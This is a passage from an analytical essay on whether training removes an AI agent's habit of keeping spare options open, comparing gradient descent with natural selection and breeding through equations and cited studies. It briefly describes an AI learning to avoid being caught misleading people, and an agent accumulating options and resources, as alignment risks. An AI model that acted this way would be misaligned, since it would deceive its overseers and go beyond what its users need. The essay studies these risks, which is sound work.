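Byrnes doesn't think developers can solve this by stopping training at the right moment, because the AI may learn other desires before the one they want. He expects an AI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, since people react when they catch it. His account also relies on a clear distinction between desires and behaviour. A person can want to visit Paris for years without doing anything about it, and an AI whose desires are separate from its behaviour could like keeping options open without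 ever having acted on that desire. Byrnes grants that this distinction is disputed for systems trained like today's language models.

### Whether varied training would expose the cost

Someone who expects training to remove the drive can reply that developers only need to vary the training. They could include games that are nearly over, rooms known to be identical and doors that lead to nothing, so that an agent would lose points by keeping its options open.

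Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find such situations automatically. A second program looks for mazes where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. The agent then trains on those mazes. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program should favour mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if training brings the agent's largest regret within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of mazes from the same collection.

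In practice, this worked better than ordinary training but not perfectly. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of the method succeeded when only 1 per cent of the mazes were revealing. The most advanced version, which used the best possible score for each maze, succeeded at every tested share above zero. When no mazes were revealing, the method could succeed only if the second program could create some by editing others.

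Even this search could miss small losses. In a game of 100 clicks worth at most 10 points each, a mistaken rescue that loses 2.5 points wastes only 0.25 per cent of the highest possible score. If training gets within 1 per cent of the best result, that mistake could happen in every game without violating the guarantee. The second program also looks for the largest losses, so it would tend to leave small ones until last.

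The guarantee also covers only situations that can arise in training. An assistant trained on tasks lasting a few hours may later run a project for months and have to decide which suppliers and spare accounts to keep. Training can't include every such decision, but it may not need to, because a network that has learned across many games to check whether a door is worth saving may do the same in games it has never seen. The mouse, too, learned to look for the cheese even though the cheese was in the corner in most of its training mazes.

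Varying the situations doesn't help if the score leaves out the cost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the revealing mazes, and the second program uses that same reward to calculate regret. The travel assistant could practise on trips to a thousand cities, but if no score included the money tied up in spare rooms, the search would not detect a problem with holding them.

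## How sharply natural selection and gradient descent punish a small waste

Even when keeping a spare option lowers the training score, it may lower it only slightly. The mistaken rescue in the game with two rooms loses an average of 2.5 points out of several hundred. Natural selection and gradient descent can both act on such a small loss, but at very different speeds, and neither will remove a habit that gains more than it loses overall.

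### When a habit with useless results still pays

Suppose an agent keeps every option of a certain kind because it can't tell in advance which ones it will use. In a share f of cases the option turns out to be useless, and the agent has given up c for nothing. In the rest, the option brings in b more than the agent gave up for it. The average gain is

(1 − f)b − fc

which is positive as long as

f < b/(b + c)

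If a useless option loses 1 point and a useful one gains 5, keeping options open gains points on average as long as fewer than five in six are useless. An agent that never uses four out of every five options it keeps still gains an average of 0.2 points per option. So an agent can lose points on most of the options it keeps without valuing options for their own sake.

Under both natural selection and gradient descent, the habit of keeping options open spreads if its average gain is positive and disappears if it is negative. Stronger selection or a higher learning rate speeds up either change. So even if gradient descent punishes waste more sharply than evolution did, that alone is no reason to expect it to remove a habit that helps on average.

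The condition can also lead training to remove too much. If nine in ten options are useless, keeping them all loses an average of 0.4 points per option. An agent that can't tell the options apart would then learn to give up all of them, including the one in ten that would have gained it 5 points.

### How fast pure waste disappears

Suppose the option never brings any benefit, so keeping it always loses c. Consider an agent with two actions, keeping the option or letting it go, and a single parameter that sets the probability p of keeping it. The parameter sets p through softmax, the function networks usually use to turn their internal numbers into probabilities. With softmax, p changes with the parameter at a rate of p(1 − p), so a small change in the parameter shifts p noticeably when p is near one half but hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1.

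This factor enters the calculation twice. A small change in the parameter changes the average score by c times p(1 − p), and the basic policy gradient method moves the parameter in proportion to that. The movement then changes p by another factor of p(1 − p). The result is

dp/dt = −(rate)(c)p²(1 − p)²

where t counts updates and the rate is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameter.

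For natural selection, let q be the share of gene copies in a population that produce the wasteful habit. The selection coefficient s is the proportional difference in fitness, so carriers with s = 0.01 leave 1 per cent fewer descendants. The share then changes by

dq/dt = −s q(1 − q)

where t counts generations. Here the factor appears only once.

To compare the two, we can set s to 0.01 and the learning rate times c to the same value. This value is reasonable for s if we imagine that door-game players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, since one useless rescue loses 3 cents out of about $3.

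| Change in how common the habit is | Policy gradient updates | Generations of selection |
|---|---|---|
| From 99% to 50% | 10,800 | 460 |
| From 50% to 1% | 10,800 | 460 |
| From 50% to 0.1% | 101,000 | 690 |

The policy gradient method is four times slower per step than selection when the agent keeps the option half the time, and about a hundred times slower when it keeps the option 1 per cent of the time. An agent that rarely keeps the option loses little, so the pressure against the habit is weak, and softmax weakens it further. A deeply ingrained habit changes just as slowly, because the agent rarely tries the alternative.

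The numbers of updates depend on the learning rate, which developers choose. A rate ten times higher would cut them to about a tenth, though steps that are too large can make training unstable. If each action has its own parameter, both parameters move and the numbers halve. Removing the last traces of the habit still takes most of the time.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this slow finish is general for agents with a separate parameter for every action in every situation, assuming the algorithm knows the exact gradient. The reward the agent still loses after t updates falls in proportion to 1/t, and for learning rates up to 1 it eventually can't fall any faster.

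In the example with one parameter, the average loss late in training is about 1/(rate × t), whatever the value of c. A habit that loses less each time therefore remains more frequent. If keeping the option lost only a tenth as much, the agent would still keep it about 1 per cent of the time after 101,000 updates, instead of 0.1 per cent. This hardly affects the training score, but it could matter later if the agent meets situations where the same habit loses far more.

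### When the second-best habit comes first

Training can also make a wasteful habit more common before removing it. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, which earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent starts by taking the worst action 94 per cent of the time. If it initially takes the best action 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If those two percentages are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 updates just to stop favouring the second-best action.

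At the start, both better actions earn far more than the agent's average, so training reinforces both. But the reinforcement is proportional to how often the agent takes each action, and in the bad case it takes the second-best action five times as often as the best one. The agent comes to take the second-best action most of the time, and for a while the best one becomes even rarer. By then the agent earns about 0.9 on average, so the best action is only slightly better than average, and the agent almost never takes it.

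Rescuing every door could be a second-best habit of this kind. A network that starts by clicking at random may lose good rooms by accident, so keeping all the doors open would help it a lot. Letting the useless ones go would help much less, so a network that first learned to rescue every door might take far longer to learn the exceptions.

Mei's example has only one situation, and the delay can be much longer in larger problems. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), the basic method can take exponentially long, or longer, to make even modest progress when the agent rarely takes the best action.

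Developers often reduce this problem by adding a bonus for varied behaviour, called an entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than 1/t. But the agent then approaches a compromise between earning reward and varying its actions. With two actions, it goes on taking the useless one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(c/τ))

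where τ is the weight on the bonus. If the useless action loses five times τ, the agent ends up taking it 0.7 per cent of the time. If it loses only as much as τ, the agent takes it 27 per cent of the time, however long training lasts. The bonus therefore speeds up the removal of expensive habits and protects cheap ones. Mei and colleagues suggest using it at first and then switching it off, which removes the protection but brings back the slow finish.

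### Policy gradients that behave like selection

The extra factor of p(1 − p) comes from measuring each update by how far it moves the parameters. A natural policy gradient measures it by how much the agent's behaviour changes. With one parameter, this amounts to dividing the update by p(1 − p), which leaves

dp/dt = −(rate)(c)p(1 − p)

This is the equation for selection, with the learning rate times c in place of s. The agent would go from keeping a useless option half the time to keeping it 1 per cent of the time in 460 updates instead of 10,800. The same method would avoid most of the delay in Mei's three-action example. With the learning rate that Mei and colleagues used, it would take about 155 updates to go from the bad starting point to choosing the best action 99 per cent of the time.

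*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains the connection through the replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads through a population in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the population's average. The basic softmax method follows a similar equation that also scales each action's reinforcement by that action's probability.

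Hennes and colleagues show the effect of this in a simple coin game. A player wins a point if its choice of heads or tails matches its opponent's, and loses one otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. A player using the basic method learns to play heads and is then slow to switch, because it has almost stopped trying tails. They compared its total with what it would have earned by playing tails throughout. The shortfall grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when they chose the best learning rate for each length of game. When they added a third action that always lost, the shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall stayed nearly constant for a player using an update that works like the replicator equation.

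The opponent's switch resembles a change in whether options are worth keeping. An agent might train first on games where rescues help and then on games where they don't. The basic method would be slow to drop the habit of keeping options open, and slow to restore it if the first kind of game returned.

Hennes and colleagues' algorithm changes one line of the basic method so that the update skips the softmax step. It adapted faster than the basic method and clearly outperformed it in simplified versions of poker and another card game, including when the rewards changed during training.

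Some widely used methods may be closer to selection than to the basic method. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that the update in PPO, the method Metoyer used for his grid puzzles, approaches the replicator equation as the steps become very small. The match is exact only if the agent correctly estimates the value of each action. In practice, training also takes larger steps, and a network uses the same parameters in many situations, so neither equation predicts exactly how long a particular habit will last.

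### From steps to years

If a generation lasts 25 years and an update takes one minute, selection needs about 11,500 years to reduce the habit from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, while the basic policy gradient method needs about seven and a half days. Getting to 0.1 per cent takes about 17,000 years of selection or 70 days of training. Even where gradient descent is much slower per step, it is tens of thousands of times faster in elapsed time.

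A commenter in *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* reaches a similar figure, estimating that selection usually takes thousands of years to produce noticeable traits in mammals and that AI training is at least 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Bacteria are an exception because they reproduce quickly.

But animals also learn during their lives. Pope (2023) compares this learning with natural selection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, and all of that learning is lost when they die. Over the same generation, differences in reproduction shift the balance of inherited traits only slightly.

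How long a useless habit takes to remove depends on whether it is learned or inherited. A monkey that has learned to keep choosing a useless icon could unlearn this within its lifetime, though its offspring might have to learn the same lesson again. If the monkey inherits a liking for available options, natural selection takes generations to remove it. Developers can copy a trained network's parameters into the next version, which then starts with whatever its predecessor learned, including any useless habits.

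### Losses smaller than luck

Both equations describe average changes and omit chance. In a real population, some animals leave many offspring and others leave none, for reasons unrelated to their genes. A gene variant can therefore become more or less common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

A population of N animals that inherit genes from two parents has 2N copies of each gene. As a rough rule, drift outweighs selection when the selection coefficient s is below 1/(2N), which is 1 in 20,000 when N = 10,000. N counts only the animals that effectively contribute to the next generation, usually fewer than the number alive.

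Selection fails below this limit because it acts too slowly compared with chance. For example, if a variant makes up half of the gene copies and reduces the number of offspring by 1 in 20,000, selection lowers its share by 0.00125 percentage points per generation, while chance typically moves the share up or down by 0.35 points. The effect of selection would add up over a very long time, but chance alone would usually make the variant universal or extinct within some tens of thousands of generations, before selection had much effect.

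Selection weakens gradually around the limit. A new variant whose harm is at the limit is about 31 per cent as likely as a harmless one to spread through the whole population. A variant a tenth as harmful is about 90 per cent as likely as a harmless one to spread, and a variant ten times as harmful is less than a ten-millionth as likely. If the number of offspring were proportional to earnings in the door game, the limit would be a loss of 0.015 cents per game, or one useless 3-cent rescue every 200 games. The larger the population, the smaller the waste that selection could remove.

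Luck affects training too. In the earlier example, the rooms' random payoffs give a player's total from 100 clicks a standard deviation of 15 cents. Suppose a network makes one useless rescue, which loses 3 cents, in half of its games. To detect this loss from the totals, we would compare average earnings in games with and without the rescue. With n games in all, the typical chance error in that comparison is 30/√n cents. After 400 games it is 1.5 cents, so a 3-cent difference would just about count as statistically significant.

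The number of games needed is roughly

n = 4σ²/(c²p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of the total, c is the cost of a rescue, and p is the share of games with a rescue. If the network makes the rescue in only 1 per cent of games, we need about 10,000 games. If the network makes it half the time but it loses only 0.3 cents, we need 40,000. Making the cost ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many games, whereas in the equations without luck it only made removal take ten times as long.

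Policy gradient updates the parameters without first running a statistical test. Each update combines a push against the waste with a random push from lucky and unlucky games. After 400 games, the total push against the rescue is about twice the typical random push. With fewer games, luck often makes the useless rescue more probable. With many more, the random pushes largely cancel out while the push against the waste keeps adding up.

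This process has no fixed limit like the one that population size sets for selection. Detecting a loss of 0.015 cents, the limit for the population of 10,000, would take about 16 million games with this much luck in the results. To remove a still smaller waste, developers could pay for more games, whereas a species can't increase its population to make selection more precise.

Developers can also reduce the effect of luck. Most of the 15-cent spread comes from clicks that have nothing to do with the rescue. If the algorithm could credit each click with only the payoff that click changed, the spread would fall to about 1.5 cents, the standard deviation for a single click, and four games would be enough instead of 400. Policy gradient methods remove some of the unrelated variation when they subtract a predicted reward, but their predictions are never perfect. The waste is harder to detect when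 a method gives every action in a long task the same final score, because that total is much noisier.

Natural selection has a similar problem because it acts on an animal's total number of offspring. A wasteful variant may spread if its carriers also have good genes for fighting disease. Sexual reproduction helps by shuffling genes into new combinations each generation. Over time, each variant appears alongside many different genes, so its own effect becomes easier to separate from theirs.

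Mei and colleagues assume in their proofs that the gradient has no noise, and leave the noisy case to future work. Noise could make the slow parts of training worse. If early bad luck leads a network to rescue a useless door in 99.9 per cent of games, the basic method needs another 101,000 updates at the earlier rate to bring that down to half, even with no more bad luck.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

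Breeders choose how much a wasteful habit reduces an animal's offspring, which nobody does in the wild, and several writers think this makes breeding a better comparison with AI training than natural selection. Drexler's comparison with domestic animals, described earlier, is about what people select for, but breeding also changes how quickly a trait disappears.

If a breeder lets carriers of a variant leave half as many young as other animals, the variant's share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent in seven generations. Under natural selection with a 1 per cent disadvantage (s = 0.01), the same fall takes 460 generations. The breeder has made a tiny waste into a disadvantage far too large for chance to mask. AI developers can do the same by adding an extra penalty for useless rescues to the training score.

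In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's arguments that AI will probably be disastrous, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He thinks breeding is a better analogy, and that it suggests a much more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's. He expects that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least within the range of behaviour that humans show now. By the same reasoning, developers who selected against a preference for useless options could probably weaken it, at least in situations like those in training.

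The analogy has critics on both sides, some of whom think it is too optimistic. Breeders start with an animal whose traits they know and whose offspring vary in fairly predictable ways, and even then domestication has taken a very long time and remains incomplete. An AI system may have traits developers don't know to look for. Breeding dogs that behave well around people also doesn't show how those dogs would behave if they were far more intelligent than their owners.

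Others think gradient descent is more powerful than the comparison suggests. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear and then choose between whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, but gradient descent can train a network to write it. On this view, training should be better than breeding at removing one unwanted habit without changing other behaviour.

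Yudkowsky disagrees. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he considers gradient descent blunter than natural selection, and so expects it to be harder to align AI this way. Pope, who wrote the objections, replies that evolution worked on people's learning process through their genome, whereas gradient descent acts on the trained system itself. Yudkowsky also cites people's taste for ice cream as an unintended product of evolution. Pope answers that ice cream did not exist while that taste was evolving, so evolution could not select against eating it, but developers can penalise an AI system for behaviour they don't want.

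For useless options, Pope's reply is convincing only where developers recognise the behaviour, because someone has to work out which rescues are useless before adding a penalty for them. The equations describe what happens once a penalty is in the score. They apply equally well to a mistaken penalty, which would train the agent to give up useful options faster too.

### Keeping options only where they pay

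The analysis so far treats the habit as a single trait that becomes more or less common. But an agent could do better by learning to keep only the useful options. In the earlier formula, keeping every option gains (1 − f)b − fc on average, while keeping only the useful ones gains (1 − f)b, so telling them apart adds fc.

Suppose half the options are useless, b is 5 and c is 1. An agent that keeps every option gains 2 points per option, and one that keeps only the useful ones gains 2.5. Both do better than an agent that keeps nothing. If the network couldn't yet tell useful options from useless ones, training would therefore first reinforce keeping them all. The extra 0.5 points per option would then favor becoming more selective.

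That reason is weak if useless options are rare. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of cases, and the learning rate times c is still 0.01. Averaged over all cases, the push against keeping them is a hundred times weaker. The basic method would take about a million updates to reduce useless rescues from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, even if the network could recognise them perfectly. For natural selection, the effective selection coefficient would be 0.0001, only twice the drift limit in a population of 10,000. The same reduction would take 46,000 generations on average, and chance would often prevent it.

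A genome also has limited room for exceptions. The human genome has about three billion letters, which hold roughly six billion bits of information. The brain has around 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. Listing the neuron that each connection leads to would take hundreds of thousands of times more information than the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore give general rules for building a brain, and learning must supply much of the detail.

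Inherited drives are probably coarse, because a genome can make an animal uneasy when something is about to disappear but can't list everything that isn't worth keeping. A person who keeps a useless door from disappearing in a computer game may be applying such a general drive to a situation their ancestors never faced. A neural network doesn't have the same limit, because gradient descent acts directly on its behaviour and can train it to treat each door differently.

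The contrast is easy to overstate, because inherited drives can depend on circumstances. Animals mostly look for food when they are hungry, for example, and genes could likewise weaken a liking for options when an animal is safe or well fed. The bottleneck limits the number and detail of these exceptions, but lifetime learning can add many more.

Networks also tend to learn simple rules when those fit the training examples, and "keep options open" is simpler than a rule with many exceptions. Simple rules help a network handle situations it hasn't seen, but it may also apply the habit where it is wasteful. Adding parameters lets a network represent more exceptions but doesn't by itself make it learn them.

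An experiment with language models shows how broadly training can change a model that already contains several complete ways of behaving. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to respond to science questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Every question began with a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly after A and refused after B, while Bob did the reverse. At first, the model took on each character about half the time.

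Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only 480 questions with label A. The model answered as Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent after label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero after label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The reward had changed which character the model used, and the model took on all of that character's other traits as well.

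Something similar could happen to option-seeking. Suppose a model contains one policy that rescues every door and another that rescues none. Training it only on games with useless doors may remove the rescues from all games, including those where a door is worth saving. Training it only on games with valuable doors may make useless rescues more common in other games. The result would depend on the policies the model already had, because training would strengthen one of those before it produced a policy that rescues only the doors worth saving.

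In the same work, training sometimes changed a model's behavior very narrowly. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose policies depended on the year mentioned in a task. Training it on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those, but it still did badly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Training it next on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those and left its performance on 2027 tasks unchanged. An agent with policies like these could stop making useless rescues in every kind of game its developers trained it on but still make them in a new kind.

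The researchers deliberately built these models to behave this way, so the experiments show that the behaviour can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The loss of reward was also much larger than the small wastes discussed here, because a model that refused a question lost the full point for it. A slight loss would change the model's policy far more slowly.

Their mathematical analysis also covers drives that don't reduce reward in training. Suppose a model mixes several fixed policies, and two of them earn the highest possible reward. As training suppresses the worse policies, it also raises the ratio of the more common of these two to the less common. Under the replicator equation, that ratio would stay the same. So if one of the two best policies includes a harmless liking for options and starts out more common, the basic method can make it even more common relative to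 the other, although the liking adds no reward.

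## What training objectives charge and pay for spare options

An agent that keeps a spare option may give up reward, use computation to consider the option, and use parameters to represent the habit. Lost reward usually lowers the training score, by an amount that depends on when the gains and losses arrive. Computation lowers the score only if developers add a penalty for it. Parameter use affects the score mainly through weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that doesn't depend on how much the habit wastes. Some objectives instead raise the score of an agent that has more options.

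### When the reward arrives

Training doesn't reward an agent for keeping an option whose benefits come only after scoring stops. An agent trained on games of 100 clicks may therefore let doors close that would have been worth keeping open in a game of 1,000.

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards even within a game. The algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of its worth. If an agent gives up c now for an option that returns b after T steps, its score rises only if

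γ^T · b > c

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an option that the agent uses 100 steps later has to return at least 2.7 points for each point given up, and one that it uses 500 steps later has to return at least 152. With γ at 0.999, these minimums fall to 1.1 and 1.6.

Many options also need upkeep. Suppose keeping a spare supplier loses an agent 1 point per step for 100 steps and then earns it 150 points. Without discounting, the agent gains 50 points. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the upkeep counts for about 63 points and the return for about 55, because the return comes at the end. Training would therefore teach the agent to drop the supplier.

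Discounting matters less when an option starts yielding points immediately. In the earlier two-room game, a rescue gives up 5 points and gains an average of 2.5 on every later click. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still worthwhile with three clicks left.

A discount of 0.99 favours the same policy as a 1 per cent chance that the game ends after each step, so it suits an agent that may be interrupted. But designers often discount because distant rewards are noisy and hard to credit to particular actions. Their agents then learn to value options as though the future were short, even when it is long.

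Discounting also makes some options look cheaper than they are. If the travel assistant has to pay a cancellation fee 100 steps after booking a spare room, the fee counts for 37 per cent of its real size. A fee due after the training episode ends doesn't count at all. An agent can therefore learn to keep options that lose money overall, as well as to drop options that would make money.

### The price of thinking about an option

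A typical network that plays the door game does the same calculations before every click, no matter how many doors are open. Ignoring a spare room therefore saves no computation that training could reward.

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, considering another approach takes more tokens (words or pieces of words), and so more time and electricity, but training often scores only the answer.

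In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this reasoning models need, using 1,880 correct responses that four models gave to maths problems. They cut the reasoning off after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. On average, 61 to 93 per cent of the steps came after the model could already answer correctly, depending on the model and the test. When a different model had to answer from the same partial reasoning, the figure was 31 to 60 per cent.

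Zhai and colleagues attribute long reasoning to the reward. They prove that if the reward depends only on the answer, no finite average length of reasoning is optimal. This holds only if further thinking keeps improving the chance of a right answer, at least slightly, because otherwise the best policy would stop where the improvement stopped. Training does seem to lead to longer reasoning. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that as training goes on, models give longer responses to problems they can already solve.

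However, steps that turn out to be unnecessary can still be useful. A model's first answer may be wrong, and a check can catch the error. Suppose the first answer is right 90 per cent of the time and a check corrects half of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 95 per cent. About 95 per cent of the correct responses would have been correct without the check, and Zhai's measure would count the check as redundant in all of those.

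Developers can make tokens count by adding a length penalty, which a survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes as a primary strategy for making reasoning efficient. In its simplest form,

score = C − λL

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty for each token.

A high penalty on tokens can remove reasoning that a model needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test on a one-billion-parameter model with λ, the penalty per token, set at 0.005, so that 200 tokens cancel out a right answer. After 50 training steps, the model's average response to a set of grade-school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. The training had still worked as designed, because the model's average score, which is its accuracy minus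 the token penalty, had risen from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting to penalise long reasoning more gently. They multiply the reward for a right answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning give a right answer 80 per cent of the time and 200 tokens give one 90 per cent of the time. The longer reasoning scores higher when γ is 0.999, but the shorter reasoning scores higher when γ is 0.998. Ayoub and colleagues prove that the best policy in a finite set maximises accuracy first and then minimises length if γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the problem and the model.

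In their experiments, discounting shortened two models' responses to the same kind of grade-school problems by 22 and 13 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. For each model, they reported the setting that gave the shortest responses while at least matching the training accuracy of a model trained without discounting, so the similar accuracy is partly a result of how they chose the setting. In a smaller model, heavier discounting reduced accuracy.

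### What the shorter responses left out

A model that writes less may have dropped repetition, or it may have stopped considering useful alternatives. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) separates the text before a model first states the correct answer from the text after it. The paper's reward for a right answer shrinks as a larger share of the response comes after that point. It also shrinks if neighbouring passages before that point are very similar.

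Training with this reward shortened two models' reasoning by an average of 41 and 40 per cent. The table shows some of the results with those from the other two methods. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems, MATH500 contains competition problems, and AIME24 contains harder ones.

| Method | Model and test | Tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting (Ayoub and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218, 170 | 91.1%, 91.1% |
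| Discounting (Ayoub and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125, 109 | 80.9%, 81.1% |
| Redundancy penalties (Zhen and colleagues) | R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME24 | 8,681, 6,077 | 28.5%, 34.0% |
| Redundancy penalties (Zhen and colleagues) | R1-Distill 7B, MATH500 | 2,836, 1,200 | 91.2%, 89.8% |
| Fixed price per token (*Selective Latent Thinking*) | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 78, 29 | 53.9%, 35.6% |

For discounting, "before" means the same model trained without discounting. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 5.5-point rise there amounts to fewer than two problems.

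Zhen and colleagues then applied their two penalties one after the other. Removing text after the first correct answer left accuracy almost unchanged. Compressing the reasoning before it eventually lowered accuracy, most of all on AIME24. These models probably lost mostly repetition, since the second penalty is heaviest on passages that restate each other and lighter on a new approach. But the first penalty also penalizes a new approach once a correct answer has appeared, even though the model has no answer key to check whether it can stop. Zhen and colleagues warn that in planning or exploration, text that looks redundant may help to preserve alternatives.

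Word counts are less certain evidence. *TRiMS* (2026) reports that training for brevity cut one model's reasoning on AIME24 from 125 steps to 51 and made words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" rarer, without reducing accuracy. The paper interprets this as the loss of repetitive hesitation, but a count of "Alternatively" doesn't show whether the word introduced a useful second approach.

Changes of mind seem to be more useful early in a response. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 responses to AIME problems and found that isolated early corrections often appeared in correct responses, while incorrect ones more often had clusters of late reversals. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong responses than in right ones of similar length. Neither comparison shows that stopping sooner would have helped, because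 hard problems may cause both the reversals and the mistakes. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, so at least some of those steps were useful.

Accuracy on a single attempt can also hide a loss of alternatives. *DeepCompress* (2025) found that shorter responses did better when a model had one attempt at a problem, but that longer ones usually overtook them when it had several. Models can also weigh alternatives without writing them down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words. On 32 per cent of questions, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. It was more accurate on those questions than on the rest. A penalty on written tokens would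 not apply to this kind of search.

A length penalty also discourages thinking about an option, but not keeping it. The travel assistant can leave three hotel bookings in place without writing anything, but it has to reason about the client's plans to decide which ones to cancel. If the score counts tokens but leaves out the client's tied-up money, training will favour keeping everything.

### Weight decay and the size of a habit

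Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update, so a parameter stays large only if optimizing the training score keeps enlarging it. Developers use weight decay mainly to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out a particular calculation. When two circuits do equally well on the training examples, weight decay favours the more efficient one, meaning the one that produces stronger outputs for the size of its parameters. The paper uses this to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and much later switches to a general rule.

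Suppose one circuit rescues every threatened door, another first checks how many clicks are left, and both earn the same reward in training. Weight decay favours whichever needs smaller parameters, which may well be the one that rescues every door, since it has less to calculate. The pressure would be the same whether a needless rescue later lost 1 point or 1,000, because weight decay penalises large parameters, not wasted reward.

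Weight decay can still gradually weaken a habit that has its own parameters and no effect on the score. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each update shrinks a parameter by one ten-thousandth of its value, so the parameter halves in about 6,900 updates. But the agent may still keep the option after the parameter shrinks. In the earlier example with one parameter, an agent that keeps an option 98 per cent of the time will keep it 88 per cent of the time once the parameter has halved. Once the parameter reaches zero, the agent is indifferent and keeps the option 50 per cent of the time. If the habit shares its parameters with useful behaviour, training on the score will keep them large.

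Researchers disagree about how much weight decay matters even for grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that networks switch to the general rule when the overall size of their parameters falls to a critical value, which depends on the strength of the decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) finds that networks can make the switch without any weight decay, while their parameters are growing. These experiments used small artificial problems, so they are weak evidence about how weight decay would affect a large model's habit of keeping options open.

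### Objectives that pay for choice

Some training objectives reward an agent for having several good things to do. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over its actions. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing, and ln k (the natural logarithm of k) if it chooses equally among k actions. The objective is

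J = E[sum over steps of (r + α · H)]

Here r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of the agent's choice, and α sets how much entropy counts. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, developed a way to train neural networks on this objective. In a situation with k separate actions worth Q₁ to Q_k, the most the agent can expect, including future bonuses, is

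V = α · ln(e^(Q₁/α) + … + e^(Q_k/α))

If all k actions are worth the same amount Q, this simplifies to Q + α ln k. With α at 0.1, four equal options are worth 0.139 more than one, so the agent would give up as much as 0.139 points of reward to have four instead of one. The designers have written this intrinsic option-seeking into the objective.

The entropy bonus depends on how good the extra options are. With α at 0.1, a second option as good as the first adds 0.069, but one that is half a point worse adds only 0.0007. Under the empowerment reward described earlier, by contrast, a room that always gave less reward still counted as an extra option. The agent gets the entropy bonus only by varying its choices, so keeping a spare door it never used would add nothing.

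Designers have practical reasons for including this bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that an agent that learns several ways to do a task explores better and can recover if something blocks one of them. It is also easier to retrain for a related task. Designers therefore value the options for these benefits, but they train the agent with a reward for the options themselves.

The entropy bonus discussed earlier, which protects habits that lose little reward, is simpler. It rewards variety only in the current choice, and Haarnoja and colleagues point out that methods with such a bonus don't lead the agent towards situations where it will have more choice later.

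Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor leading to four identical doors and a corridor leading to one, and each door gives a reward of 1 point. With α at 0.1, the best policy under the maximum-entropy objective takes the first corridor 80 per cent of the time, because having four doors raises that corridor's value. An agent with the simpler bonus picks each corridor half the time. If entering the first corridor loses the agent 0.1 points, the maximum-entropy agent takes it 60 per cent of the time and the agent with the simpler bonus 27 per cent. The simpler bonus makes the choice of corridor more random, but the number of doors beyond doesn't affect that choice.

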